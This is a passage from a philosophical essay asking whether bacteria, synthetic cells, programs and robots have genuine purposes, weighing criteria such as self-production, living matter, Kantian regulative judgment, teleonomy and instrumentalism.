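| Cell with a synthetic genome | Disputed | Disputed | No | Yes | Self-maintenance, perhaps selection |
| Dormant spore | Yes | Disputed | No | Disputed | Selection, perhaps self-maintenance |
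| Virus | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Selection |
| Food-seeking vehicle | Yes | Yes, slightly | No | No | Selection |
| Avida program | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Selection |
| Imagined robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Selection, perhaps self-maintenance or desire |

The last column lists "selection" wherever Basl and Sandler's argument would apply, though that argument is weak. None of these cases shows any sign of feeling, so if having a good requires feeling, the whole column should be empty.

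Whether an Avida program is flexible is disputed. It performs the right calculation on whatever numbers it receives, and some programs behave differently with different inputs, but if a mutation damages its copying instructions, it does nothing to restore them. It gets a "no" in the column for making its own parts because it makes offspring rather than parts of itself. A lineage of programs might do better, for the reasons given earlier.

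Whether the robot maintains itself depends on where its new motor comes from. Suppose it takes the motor from a storeroom that people stock. Syn3.0 also takes in supplies that people provide, but a building block such as an amino acid does no job in the cell until the cell joins it to others to make an enzyme. The motor already works when the robot picks it up. In the organizational theorists' terms, the cell produces its own constraints, while the robot only installs ones made elsewhere.

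Even this distinction isn't perfectly sharp. People can't make vitamin C, and the body uses it more or less unchanged. Requiring a system to make every working part would therefore exclude human beings, so the requirement has to be that it makes most of them, or the most important ones. The robot with a storeroom falls far short of that, though a robot that dug up ore and made its own motors, sensors and chips would not.

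### Which criteria exclude the robot?

Requiring a history of selection excludes the chance duplicate but not the robot, which has such a history. One could, like Popa, require a history free of human intentions. But nobody intended the robot's controller to spread, and this requirement would also disqualify the sugar-seeking of the specially bred bacteria as genuine teleology.

Flexible behaviour and self-models favour the robot over the bacterium, the opposite of what defenders of the bacterium want. The robot adjusts to more disturbances than *E. coli* does, and far more than syn3.0. It also has a self-model, which no bacterium is known to have. A standard strict enough to exclude the vehicle would also exclude every bacterium, but not the robot. Butlin's requirement of learning has the same drawback.

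Requiring a system to be producing its own parts right now excludes the robot with a storeroom, but it also excludes a dry spore. Requiring only that the system be able to produce its own parts includes the spore. Every bacterium in the table has this capacity, including the one without ancestors, the specially bred one and the ones with synthetic genomes. The vehicle, the Avida program, the robot with a storeroom and the virus don't have it.

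This is a strong point in favour of self-production, but it doesn't prove that self-production is what makes an end genuine. A criterion can match people's existing judgments without explaining why those judgments are right. People may be reluctant to attribute purposes to anything that isn't alive, and self-production is close to a definition of life. The criterion also doesn't exclude a robot that makes all its own parts unless a further condition is added.

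### Does it have to be living matter?

One could also require that the system consist of living matter, but the material isn't enough without the organization. If someone bursts a bacterium with detergent, all its molecules are still in the tube, but nothing there is seeking food. Washing powder contains enzymes that bacteria made, and the purpose of those enzymes is now to remove stains from people's clothes.

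It is harder to test whether the material is necessary, because all the self-producing systems biologists know of use much the same chemistry. But the particular molecules matter less than one might think. Syn1.0 began inside another species' membrane, and Goldraij notes that within a few hours it had replaced the membrane's molecules with its own. It remained the same working cell throughout. *Evo-Inspired Engineering of Radical Phenotypes and Emergent Traits* describes some researchers' hope of building cells entirely from the bottom up and using them to study evolution. If such a cell used an unfamiliar molecule in place of DNA but still rebuilt itself from its food, it would be odd to say it had no ends just because of that molecule.

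Living matter seems to be a stand-in for self-production, and a fairly reliable one so far. The usual argument for requiring it is that living matter constantly breaks down and needs renewal, whereas metal lasts. That argument is about self-production and doesn't depend on carbon. Spores are also durable, and this doesn't count against them. Living matter could be a separate criterion if only living matter could feel, but that would need its own argument, and it would count in the bacterium's favor only if bacteria feel something.

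### Perhaps neither has purposes

All these comparisons assume that an ordinary bacterium has genuine purposes. Kant thought we could not know this. He held that the idea of a natural purpose is a regulative principle, which only guides how we investigate objects, rather than a constitutive one, which states what they are like. We usually understand a whole by seeing how its parts produce it, but in an organism the parts also seem to depend on the whole. The only familiar way for a whole to shape its parts is for someone to plan it beforehand, as a watchmaker does. So we study organisms as if a plan had shaped them, without claiming that one did.

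Nahas explains that for Kant, matter on its own would be very unlikely to produce the kind of order found in organisms and artefacts, but only organisms produce themselves. On Kant's view, the bacterium and the vehicle therefore still differ, but the difference lies in how we judge them rather than in the things themselves. We have to think of the bacterium as a natural purpose, whereas we can understand the vehicle by reading its program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some researchers in the early nineteenth century turned this into a method, treating the organism as both means and end while looking for the physical and chemical processes at work in it.

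In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the term "teleonomy" for adapted, goal-directed systems, so that biologists could describe what organisms do without invoking final causes. Ernst Mayr narrowed the term in 1974, calling a process teleonomic if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". In organisms this was the genetic program, which is shaped by natural selection and carried out as the organism develops.

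Mayr's definition removes the asymmetry between the bacterium and the vehicle, because the vehicle's control table is literally a program and selection produced it too. The definition also partly fits syn1.0, because researchers moved its "program" from a file into a cell. But the synthetic genome did nothing until they put it into a cell that could already read it. A genome and the rest of the cell depend equally on each other, so a program explains less of the bacterium's behaviour than of the vehicle's.

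Instrumentalists today judge talk of purpose by how useful it is. The philosopher Michael Ruse wrote in 1981 that biologists treat organisms as designed because they look designed, which makes biological teleology an analogy with artefacts. Goldraij reports a more social version from Pablo Schyfter, who used synthetic biology to argue that scientific communities assign functions collectively and that organisms don't have them on their own. Dennett advised treating a system as having beliefs and desires whenever this predicts its behaviour. His advice is often read as instrumentalism too, although he thought the patterns it reveals are real.

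It is useful to describe *E. coli*, the vehicle and the robot as looking for food, and an instrumentalist can do so without asking which of them is really looking. They still differ in self-production, but that is a difference in chemistry and engineering, and it doesn't give one of them a purpose that the others lack.

We lose little explanatory power if we deny that bacteria have purposes. The biochemist Jacques Monod split the question of why a bacterium heads for sugar into two parts. Feedback mechanisms explain how it keeps heading there, and natural selection explains why bacteria have those mechanisms. Neither explanation involves a purpose. Even the 149 mysterious genes in syn3.0 pose no difficulty for this account, since the mystery was what the genes' products do in the cell.

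Malfunction is harder to account for. If a mutation makes the flagellar motors turn only clockwise, the cell tumbles in place and can't reach food. Proteins can fully explain the tumbling, but on this view the motor has failed only relative to someone's interest in how motors usually work. A related problem is that if teleonomy is merely a description, saying that the cell swims in order to find food describes a pattern that needs explaining and can't be part of the explanation.

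Instrumentalism is also hard to apply to every purpose. A tool is useful to somebody for something, so the people who find talk of purpose useful must have purposes themselves. If those purposes are also only useful ways of speaking, it is unclear whom they are useful to. An instrumentalist can avoid this by allowing that people really have purposes and that bacteria and programs don't. This treats the bacterium and the vehicle alike, but the instrumentalist must still explain where, among the animals between a bacterium and a person, real purposes begin.
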